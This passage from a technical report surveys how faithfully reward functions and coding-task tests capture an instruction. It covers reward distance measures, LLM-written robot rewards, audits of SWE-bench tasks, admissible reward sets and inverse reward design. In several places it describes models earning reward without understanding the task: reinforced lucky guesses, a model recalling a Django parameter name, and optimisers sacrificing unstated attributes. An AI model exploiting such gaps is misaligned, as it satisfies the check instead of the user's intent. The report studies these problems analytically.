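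Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. STARC improved on the other two, though by less than the theory might suggest. On a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct answer was 0. The distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a randomly generated reward and 1.71 for its exact opposite. The order was right, but the 0.90 figure on its own would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge fidelity.

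STARC depends on how the environment works, so it can give a different distance from EPIC for the same two reward functions. In a room without a vase, R1 and R2 rank all policies alike, so their STARC distance is 0. Their EPIC distance can still be above 0 if the sample includes made-up transitions in which a vase breaks. STARC is the right measure for a robot that will stay in that room, but EPIC is more useful if the designer plans to use the reward elsewhere.

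*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) deals with the case where rewards are known for only a few transitions. A grid of 100 squares with four actions has 40,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's usual estimate divides by the number of transitions that should be present, so missing ones distort the averages. In a simulation with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues applied random potential shaping 1,000 times and computed one canonical reward each time. Shaping should not change this reward, and it didn't when all transitions were present. The reward's standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

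Their measure, the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD), builds its averages from the states that actually follow one another in the data. Doing only that would leave some shaping behind, so they add four further terms whose shaping cancels the remainder:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

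S₁ and S₂ contain the states that follow s′ and s, respectively. S₃ contains all starting states in the sample, and S₄ contains the states that follow those. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. If few of the ordinary forward transitions are missing, the worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

In tests on two grid-like environments, SRRD needed less data than EPIC or DARD to recognise shaped copies of the same reward. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, across 28 combinations of environment and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest on hand-specified rewards, some of which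 the researchers had modified with the kind of shaping that SRRD removes.

These comparisons leave out STARC because estimating the value function V can take about as much computation as training a policy, and direct comparison is supposed to avoid that computation.

Missing data is often a smaller problem for reward code than in these tests, because one can run the program on any transition the simulator can represent. The reference may be harder to query. If it consists of a person's scores for a few dozen videos, most transitions have no reference value.

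### What a single reference can't tell

All these measures assume that the reference is right. A test that only checks delivery passes all three readings. A more detailed reference would catch the broken vase, but it would also treat every choice its author made as a standard. Suppose a benchmark adopts R2. Then R1 has a distance of 0.45, and R3, which also keeps the robot away from people, has a distance of 0.34. R3's robot loses 2 points for taking four extra steps. If the designer would have welcomed the caution, or never had a view on it, these numbers reflect a disagreement with the benchmark's author and are weak evidence about R3's fidelity to the designer. Comparing the code with several acceptable readings would avoid privileging one, but the measures above take only one at a time.

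Different people often write the instruction and the success test. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, point out that they may want different or even contradictory things. In their example, a user asks the system to "make humanoids stand up", and an expert's success test checks whether the torso is above a certain height. A humanoid that kneels upright could pass if the threshold is low enough.

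They have GPT-4 reconcile the user's description with the expert's success code before the search for a reward begins. GPT-4 expands the description into a fixed template that lists the objects involved, their goal states, the starting conditions and what may happen after the goal. The model that writes the reward receives the new description but not the success code. If a task has no success test, GPT-4 writes one, using another task in the same environment as an example.

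Heng and colleagues treat conflict as a risk but don't report how often it occurs. In their tests on four tasks, reconciliation alone improved the results only marginally, and most of the gain came from other parts of the system. Even a larger gain would have been hard to interpret, because once a model has rewritten the description with access to the test, the reward should do better on the test whether or not the test captures what the user meant. The procedure has no step in which the user approves the new description.

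*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that searches for a reward function without using a human-written test. A language model reads descriptions of the robot and the task, reasons about what good behaviour would look like, and proposes a metric. A second call turns the metric into code, along with a rule for ranking candidate rewards. The system does this three times, and the resulting analysers vote on which reward is best.

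Voting helps if one analyser picks a silly metric, but not if the description omits something that none of the analysers thinks of. Given "Bring the cup to the table", all three might well measure the distance between cup and table, and so agree on a reward that doesn't penalise breaking the vase. Gleave and colleagues' proposal for cases with no reference has the same weakness. They suggest grouping rewards by distance and trusting the larger groups, because several methods arrived at a similar result. This is reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes, but if 12 of 16 programs come from the same model and all leave out the vase, the largest group is the wrong one to trust.

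Cardenoso and Caarls checked the final rewards against metrics they had written by hand. On five tasks, the best of ten LEARN-Opt runs roughly matched or beat the best of ten Eureka runs. The average run of either system did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. The best run was also identified using the hand-written metrics, so a user without them would have needed another way to find it. The experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and a stronger one might fail less often.

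The hand-written metrics also include details that the instruction leaves open. For the instruction "Open the cabinet door", Cardenoso and Caarls count the time steps during which a *drawer* is open by at least 0.35. Eureka's test for the same instruction, in an older simulator, required a door position above 0.39. Counting time steps favours a robot that opens the drawer quickly and keeps it open, which the instruction doesn't ask for. These choices are all defensible, but the same reward could score well on one reference and badly on the other, even though its fit to the instruction hasn't changed.

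Another approach is to keep the success test and add a separate score for how well the behaviour follows the instruction, as Lee and colleagues did for their Reward Design Agent (RDA). On 12 short tabletop tasks, the two scores mostly agreed. RDA scored 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, and Eureka scored 0.87 for both. On four longer humanoid tasks, RDA's alignment was 0.70 against Eureka's 0.47, but its success rate of 0.42 was slightly lower than Eureka's. Comparing only the average success rates would favour Eureka, even though its humanoid threw a package on one of the four tasks.

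The way Lee and colleagues measured alignment may account for part of this gap. RDA chooses its rewards using a language model's ratings of videos, and the final score is also based on such ratings. That probably favours RDA over Eureka, whose search used no videos.

A low score also may not always reflect a departure from the instruction. On the package task, RDA's humanoid at first pushed with its torso, which Lee and colleagues count as a violation. But the instruction doesn't mention hands, and leaning on a box is a way of maintaining contact with it. GPT-5 added the requirement to use hands when it turned the instruction into subtasks, one of which was "Place both hands on the rear face of the box". After watching the videos, GPT-5 changed the reward function to give no reward for moving the package forward unless both hands were touching it.

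Lee and colleagues wrote the instruction themselves, so they can fairly say they meant the humanoid to use its hands. GPT-4.1 was given only the instruction and the video. If it marked the humanoid down for using its torso, it was applying a requirement that the instruction doesn't contain.

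## How faithful are the tests that serve as rewards for coding agents?

When a system writes reward code for a robot, an evaluator can compare that code with a separate reference. Coding agents usually train on the reference itself, which is a set of tests. The agent changes a program and earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, call this kind of signal the most faithful reward for fixing reported problems, because success depends on whether the change works. But a test checks only what its author decided to check, and most of these authors did not write their tests to serve as rewards.

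### From a repository change to a reward

Most of the tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and collaborate on it. A user reports a problem in an *issue*. A developer then submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that often contains both a fix and new tests for it. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which builds language models at Alibaba, turns such changes into training tasks. The team's pipeline separates the fix from the tests and restores the code to how it was before the change. The issue becomes the instruction and the tests become the reward. The team built 807,693 of these tasks automatically.

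The pipeline checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. Other collections rely on the same check. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows only that an agent can earn the reward. The tests might still reject a different correct fix or accept a wrong one.

For example, Django, a framework for building websites, has a component for choosing dates that crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The goal stated in the issue was to stop the crash. The developer who fixed it made the component return the text "0-0-0" for such input, and the test requires exactly that text. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe another fix, which returns the values from the request, as the component already does for other invalid dates. This also stops the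 crash, but it earns a reward of 0.

The person who reported the crash may well have had no opinion about the return value. The developer had to choose one, and it made sense to write a test that protects the choice from accidental changes. But the same test becomes a problem when it is used to grade people or programs that never saw the choice. Suppose somebody solved the cup task with route B and wrote a test requiring delivery in exactly 6 steps. Route C would fail, although it delivers the cup and avoids both the vase and the person.

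Tests can also check too little. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct changes that passed the tests on their audited tasks and showed that 26.1% of them had the side effect of breaking something that had worked before.

### The Qwen Team's two questions

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) separately checks whether the instruction matches the intended task and whether the tests match the instruction. The two checks are separate because an issue may record only part of what the project wanted. The rest may be in conversations, old conventions or the maintainers' expectations.

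Its examples show how different the resulting faults can be. One instruction is just the words "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for an unrelated operator. Another refers to comments in a private chat channel, where somebody had apparently settled the requirements but the agent couldn't read them. A third is to write code that deletes a dataset, and its test requires an output message that contains a spelling mistake.

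The team built a language-model judge to find such tasks automatically. It can explore the repository, run commands and read the tests. The team compared the judge's answers with human labels using F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the judge's positive answers that match the human labels) and *recall* (the share of the human positives that the judge finds). Across five versions of the judge, F1 was between 91 and 95 for the clarity of the instruction, but only between 75 and 81 for the match between instruction and tests. Judging the match is harder because the judge has to work out from the code which behaviour the tests cover.

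Adding worked examples to the prompt raised F1 on the second question from 75.0 to 78.7, and also showing the judge the original fix raised it to 81.2. The same additions lowered F1 for clarity from 93.8 to 90.8. Without them, taking a majority of five votes instead of three gave an F1 of 78.4 on the second question. All the scores for that question are consistent with a set of just 47 positive cases, so a few tasks may account for these differences.

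The high clarity score, an F1 of 95, also shows only that the judge and the annotators largely agree on which instructions are workable. The judge has no access to what the issue's author had in mind, and it is instructed to decide whether the description would let an engineer make a meaningful attempt at a fix. "Bring the cup to the table" should pass, because an engineer would know how to start, but a workable instruction can still omit something its author cared about.

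The team then compared tasks by how often one of its internal models solved them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it solved often, so repeated failure doesn't necessarily mean that a task is hard. Training another internal model on filtered tasks improved its results on the SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro benchmarks and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this gain could come from an easier mix of tasks, since filtering removes many that the model never solves.

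### How common are tests that demand unstated details?

The benchmarks have the same fault, even after careful screening. In 2024, OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

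OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a helper function with a name the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, they required functions that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. As *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) notes, these were selected hard tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it implies at least 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the 500.

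OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which adds human-written requirements to each issue. In July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. After software agents reviewed tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the share of broken tasks as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

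That 30% includes misleading prompts and overly lenient tests as well as strict tests and omitted requirements, so it overstates how often a test rejects a correct solution. The figures from both audits are OpenAI's own estimates, and its models compete on these benchmarks.

Other researchers have since made their own counts. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to judge whether every correct fix a competent developer might write would pass the tests, and flagged a task only if both answers were no. *PAIChecker* (2026) looks for pull requests that don't match their issues. *TestJack* (2026) covers DeepSWE, a benchmark with prompts written from scratch and reviewed. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and counted a fault only when they had run an alternative fix and the tests rejected it.

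| Count | Tasks | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified | flawed tests or description | 59.4% |
| OpenAI | 731 in SWE-bench Pro | any of four faults, including lenient tests | about 30% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 in SWE-bench Verified | some reasonable fix would fail | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 in SWE-bench Pro | some reasonable fix would fail | 35% |
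| *PAIChecker* | 500 in SWE-bench Verified | pull request and issue don't match | 13.6% |
| *TestJack* | 113 in DeepSWE | prompt omits a requirement that most successful models skip | 25.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 in SWE-Gym | tests reject a reasonable alternative fix | 55% |

The shares aren't comparable because their definitions differ too much, and most of the counts depend on language models' judgments of what is reasonable. Still, unstated requirements are clearly common, and the DeepSWE result suggests that GitHub's untidy discussions are not the only cause.

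A high pass rate doesn't prove that the instruction was complete. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's written reasoning included a note that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Here the reward favoured knowing what the original developers did, which is different from understanding the issue.

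### Dropping the unclear tasks

The obvious remedy is to remove tasks whose instructions and tests disagree, and the easiest way to do that is to drop every task a model never solves. In the sample of original SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved.

They compared this shortcut with a proper audit by training a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks. Averaged over three runs, the model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro when trained on the audited set than when trained on original tasks of similar difficulty. Just replacing the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired instruction, so the improvement came mainly from replacing faulty tasks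 with sound ones.

The shortcut fails because the training algorithm has the model attempt each task eight times and compares the attempts with one another. If all eight fail, the model has no difference to learn from, so a faulty task that it never solves wastes computing time but teaches it almost nothing. The damage comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves. On the Django task, an attempt that happened to return "0-0-0" would earn the reward and one that followed the existing code would not, so training would reinforce the lucky guess. Faulty tasks of this kind supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that the model learned from.

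There is good reason to remove faulty tasks from training data, although a strict audit can discard much of it. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check and kept 7,500. They rejected 9,379 because the tests didn't match the issue, and in more than half of those the tests were too loose.

However, removing unclear tasks is a nearly circular way to measure fidelity to short instructions, because it removes the instructions that leave points open. Suppose six of ten instructions settle every point that the tests check, and the other four each leave one point open, as the cup instruction does with the vase. A system that follows everything the instructions state, but guesses only one of the four open points the way the tests require, scores 7 out of 10. Without the four unclear instructions, it scores 6 out of 6, even though it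 handles open points no better than before.

The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured have a related limit, because people had already checked the tasks in both benchmarks. OpenAI had screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and engineers had repaired or removed many unclear tasks in the revised version of SWE-bench Pro. The results are therefore mostly evidence that cleaner training data helps with checked instructions, and weaker evidence about a designer who types two words and expects the agent to work out the rest. Some researchers instead delete details from coding tasks to see whether the agent asks about them.

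### Stating the detail or loosening the test

A task can also stay in the set if somebody adds the missing detail to the instruction. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision of SWE-bench Pro, which repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks for various faults. In 141 of the 480, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement the instruction didn't state. The team repaired 119 of these and discarded the other 22 because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

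In one task, a security scanner had to list the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the instruction led agents to use the folder name, so their code reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the original fix removed ".app". With a revised instruction that mentioned removing it, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

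Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added missing requirements to SWE-Gym tasks. On average, their model solved each repaired task 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Many of its earlier failures were evidently due to missing information rather than a lack of skill.

On the revised SWE-bench Pro, the best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The high scores are due partly to clearer instructions and partly to repairs to the grading software. The details added to the instructions came from the original fix and its tests. Nobody asked the people who had requested the changes whether they cared about details such as the ending of a file name. The instructions and the tests now agree because engineers rewrote the instructions to fit the tests, much as GPT-4 reconciled task descriptions with success tests in the work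 by Heng and colleagues. Adding "in exactly 6 steps" to the cup instruction would make it match the route B test in the same way, whether or not the designer wanted that route.

When an instruction leaves a point open, loosening the test allows solutions to differ on that point. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests for tasks they had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had faulted, 29% of failed solutions passed, so part of the effect comes just from making tests weaker. They treat the resulting increases in benchmark scores as upper bounds.

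One of their cases shows both the benefit and the risk of loosening a test. An issue asked Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to store its data under `~/.local/share`. The original test required a different folder, and none of the 30 leading systems passed. All 30 of their solutions passed the loosened test, including one that used the location named in the issue. But the new test would also accept a folder such as `/tmp/pylint`, which has no basis in the issue. To loosen a test properly, someone has to decide which answers are acceptable, and the issue doesn't always provide enough information for that.

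## Can fidelity be defined against a set of acceptable rewards?

A test can allow for more than one acceptable reading of an instruction by accepting several different fixes, and evaluators can treat reward functions the same way. The *admissible set* of an instruction contains every reward function that is an acceptable reading of it. Suppose the set for "Bring the cup to the table" is R1, R2 and R3, which leaves open whether the vase and the person matter.

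The idea of a set of acceptable rewards is older than reward code. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls it the *feasible reward set* and uses it for planning when the reward is only partly known.

### Four measures

In symbols, the regret of a policy π under a reading R is

reg(R, π) = max J(π′; R) − J(π; R), where the maximum is over all policies π′

The cup robot has only four trajectories to choose from, so one table holds all the regrets:

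| Trajectory | Under R1 | Under R2 | Under R3 | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (breaks the vase) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2.67 |
| B (passes close to the person) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C (keeps clear of both) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| D (stays put) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.67 |

The simplest measure is *membership*, which counts a generated reward as faithful if it belongs to the set. Doubling every number in R2 gives a reward that isn't on the list but leads to the same behaviour, so the set should include rescaled and potential-shaped versions of its members. Even then, membership is all or nothing, so a reward that deducts 5.9 points for the vase instead of 6 falls outside the set, just like one that leaves out the cup.

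*Regret under the most favourable reading* is the lowest number in each row. It is 0 for A, B and C, since each is the best route under one of the readings. It is 5 for D, so a reward that makes the robot stay put, such as R3 with another 0.6 points deducted per step, is wrong under every reading. The differences among A, B and C come from what the instruction leaves open.

This measure can be too lenient when an evaluator applies it to one room at a time. The earlier reward that ranks the deliveries C, A, B sends the robot along C, the best route under R3. In a second room, where a chair blocks C, it sends the robot along A, the best remaining route under R1. The lowest regret is 0 in each room, although no single reading makes both routes the best available. If the evaluator instead adds up the regrets over the two rooms before taking the minimum, the totals are 3 under R1, 7 under R2 and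 1 under R3, so the lowest is 1.

*Worst-case regret* is the highest number in each row. It is lowest for B, at 2. The 2012 paper calls the reading that produces the highest regret the *witness*. A's witness is R2, so the main concern for A is the vase. B's witness is R3, so the main concern for B is the person. The *minimax regret* of the set is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can reach. Among these four trajectories it is 2, so 2 points of the risk come from the instruction itself. A's worst case is 5, and the other 3 points were avoidable.

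Worst-case regret doesn't require a probability for each reading of the instruction. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that it needs only samples that adequately cover the possibilities.

*Expected regret* does need probabilities. With equal weights, B has the lowest average, at 1. C has a lower expected regret than B only if the probability of R3 is above one half, and A does only if the probability of R1 exceeds that of R3 plus five times that of R2. The policy with the lowest expected regret also has the highest average return, so using this measure is equivalent to replacing the set with a single reward, the mean of its members. The measure does not depend on whether the regret is spread evenly over the readings or concentrated in one.

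Worst-case and expected regret also depend on the scale of each reward. Multiplying R3 by 10 leaves C as the best route under R3, but it raises B's regret there from 2 to 20, so C then has the lowest worst-case regret. One remedy is to divide each regret by the gap between the best and worst returns under that reading. C then has the lowest worst-case regret, at 0.375 compared with 0.40 for B. The raw numbers are comparable here because all three readings give 10 points for delivery and deduct half a point per step, but reward programs from separate calls to a language model may not share a unit.

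### The designer's own reward as evidence

Someone has to supply the set of acceptable rewards and, for expected regret, their weights. One source of evidence is a reward that the designer has already written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such a reward as an observation about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environments they had in mind. The same reward may be arbitrary in other environments.

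Their model writes each reward as a list of weights w on features φ, such as the number of broken vases. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and M̃ the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[w* · φ(ξ)] )

where ξ is the trajectory that the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃. The more true reward this behaviour earns, the more likely the designer is to write w̃. The constant β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns the formula around and gives a probability for each possible w*. The calculation is expensive because it requires predicting the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

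In the cup example, suppose the designer could have written R1, R2 or R3, each is equally likely to be the true reward, β is 1 and the robot always takes the best route. The designer writes R1. If the training room had no vase and no person, the robot would have gone straight to the table under any of the three rewards. The choice of R1 is therefore no evidence about which reward is true, and each keeps its probability of one third.

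If the training room contained both the vase and the person, R1 would have led to a broken vase, so a designer who cared about vases would probably have written something else. The probability of R1 then rises to about 94%, with R3 at 6% and R2 below 1%. Route A now has the lower expected regret, at 0.2 against just over 1 for B. The same line of code can therefore support very different conclusions about the vase, depending on where the designer tested it.

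Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world they call Lavaland. A simulated designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. Every weight on lava produces the same behaviour on the training map, so all of them remain plausible. The robot samples rewards from the resulting distribution and plans a path that does well under the worst of them.

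Robots that took the written reward literally entered the lava more often than robots that used this method. This was also true in a harder version, where the robot saw 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of a terrain label, and none of the measurements marked lava. All methods did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The difficulty for this method was that it had to use a reward linear in the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those measurements.

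The formula describes a designer's choices, but no people wrote rewards in these experiments. Applying it to code from a language model is reasonable if the designer watched the robot and approved the result. If nobody watched, the code is mainly evidence about the language model.

A designer can also provide several rewards. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combined these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. Compared with writing a single reward for all the environments, this took 51.4% less time on average over two studies and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the study on a grid, however, participants first saw the behaviour that a hidden reward produced and were asked to reproduce it. They therefore had a definite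 target, which someone writing a short instruction may lack.

### Wording

The words of an instruction can convey more than the action it requests. If the designer says "take the cup round the vase", the robot should take route B. Many rewards make B the best route, but the mention of the vase suggests which of them the designer has in mind.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, turn this into a model of the speaker. An utterance u depends on the speaker's preferences θ and the options available, M:

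P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

The P_action term covers words chosen to get the right thing done now, and P_reward covers words chosen to describe the speaker's general preferences. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer θ from the utterance.

To test this, they built a dataset called FLIGHTPREF. One player received preferences over eight flight features, such as price and airline, and described the preferred flight out of three to a second player. The two repeated this with new flights and scored more if the second player chose correctly without asking for help. The dataset contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

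Lin and colleagues measured how often the inferred preferences identified the best of three new flights. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only which flight the speaker meant and 57.8% for one that used only the description of preferences. Knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%. People's wording helped, but a wide set of rewards remained possible.

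These figures may also overstate how well the method works, because the evaluation used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. The players' preferences were randomly assigned numbers, so the model couldn't rely on most people liking cheap flights. Lin and colleagues also describe an ambiguity that affects instructions to robots as well as to travel agents. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may mention the airline only to identify the flight.

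### The state of the room

An intact vase in the middle of a busy room is itself a kind of evidence. People have walked through the room many times without breaking it, so they probably care about it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, base a method on this observation. Their algorithm considers the ways in which a person could have acted before the robot arrived, and works out which rewards make the present state likely:

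P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(τ | θ) over all past trajectories τ that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the state of the room when the robot first encounters it, and θ again stands for the person's preferences. The algorithm picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer specified.

In small grid worlds, the robot avoided a vase that the specified reward ignored. It also inferred that it should pick apples, because a basket already held some. In another test, it used up a battery to keep a toy train running. Methods that penalise change failed this test unless the specified reward included the train, because they treat a used battery as damage whether or not the owner wants the train to run.

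The method failed when the vase stood somewhere the person had no reason to go. The vase would have stayed intact whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot had no evidence of care and broke it on the way to its goal. The two methods that penalise change left the vase intact. Shah and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew how its environment worked and had a hand-written list of features, including broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and reproduced particular movements of simulated robots from a single state.

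For the cup robot, this evidence could separate R1 from R2 but would do little to separate R2 from R3, because walking close to somebody usually leaves no trace in the room.

### Several people and several samples

Evaluators could also ask several people how they read the instruction, but they would then have to decide whether a reading is admissible when one person accepts it or only when most people do. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement on their list if one of three reviewers considered it important, which made the list demanding. Applying the same rule to readings would make the set permissive, since route A would pass if just one person didn't mind about the vase.

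The share of people who hold each reading can serve as its weight. If seven people out of ten would protect the vase, that share is a reasonable starting guess about an unknown designer, but it doesn't establish what the particular designer wants, who may be among the other three. Multiplying together evidence from several people, as Ratner and colleagues do with evidence from one person, would be a mistake because the people may want different things.

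Samples from a language model are easier to get. A single round of Eureka produces 16 reward programs. Suppose 12 of them amount to R1, three to R2 and one to R3. Under a majority vote, the robot would follow R1 and break the vase. Expected regret with these weights is 1.13 for A and 0.88 for B, so the robot goes around. The four minority programs change the choice because a needless detour loses 1 point, while breaking a vase that matters loses 5 under R2. With 14 programs for R1 and one for each of the others, A would have the lower expected regret.

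The weights in this calculation measure how often the model writes each kind of program. They may not match how often designers want that kind, and a concern that appears in none of the model's programs gets no weight. If the same model wrote the reward under evaluation, the test is nearly circular, because the model's usual reading of the instruction will almost always be in the set.

### What unlimited data would leave open

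More evidence shrinks the set, though often not to a single reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain when the data are unlimited. They describe a data source as a function f that turns the true reward R* into observations, such as demonstrations. Any other reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*) fits those observations perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't rule it out. When such a reward exists, R* is only *partially identifiable* from that source.

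How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on the source of the data. Perfect demonstrations reveal which actions are best in each state that the demonstrator visits, but not by how much. Comparisons between pairs of complete runs reveal more if people choose wrongly more often when two runs are close in value, because their error rate then shows how far apart the runs are. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, the only things left undetermined are potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach.

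Error-free comparisons are less informative than ones with some errors, because they show only the order of a designer's preferences. If we know that the designer ranks B above C and C above A, we still can't tell whether a 10% risk of breaking the vase is worth taking to save four steps.

This ambiguity is often harmless. If a designer only wants the best policy for the same environment, any reward that remains after unlimited demonstrations in every state will do. The same is true of most other sources in the paper, though error-free comparisons are the main exception. In this report's terms, the set may still contain many rewards, but at least one policy has zero regret under all of them.

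Rewards that fit the same data equally well can have different averages when the environment changes. If the cup robot's grasp succeeds half the time, as in the earlier example, a reward of 1,000 for success and −990 for failure has the same average as a true reward of 10 and 0, so the two can't be distinguished using many sources of data. If a new gripper raises the success rate to 90%, the true reward averages 9 and the other averages 801. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward that fitted the old data perfectly can have any average value.

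The proof only shows that such rewards exist. A learning method biased toward simple rewards may never choose one, and the problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, not on what happens next. The paper also assumes that some true reward generated the data by a known process, which is doubtful for people in general and more so for a designer who hasn't made up their mind. But the proof is still a reason to keep readings in the set even when they agree in every room tested so far.

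### The cost of leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a further argument for including readings with terms that nobody stated. It models a person who cares about a set of attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends up at its lowest possible value.

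The lowest value may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or very bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The person's utility then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes. In their example of a content recommendation system, the reward can include any two of four attributes, two of which are advertising revenue and community well-being. For every pair, the person is eventually worse off than at the start.

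The cup robot shows the first effect but not the second. Under R1, it breaks the vase to save two steps, but the vase can only break once, so the regret stops at 5. If the vase stands off the direct route, leaving it out of the reward does no harm, because the robot can take the fastest route without breaking it. The theorem fits better when a system has a lot of power over its surroundings and keeps finding new things to sacrifice for more reward.

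Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the same worry by counting information. They ask how many bits about the designer's true reward r* a written reward r̂ must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which is no higher than what the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of r* would achieve. The bound is

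I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V†, v)

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and v is close to the true value of optimising an arbitrary reward, with an allowance for its variability. KL measures how far apart two probabilities are. With V† at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, while the sentence "Bring the cup to the table" takes 208 bits as plain text.

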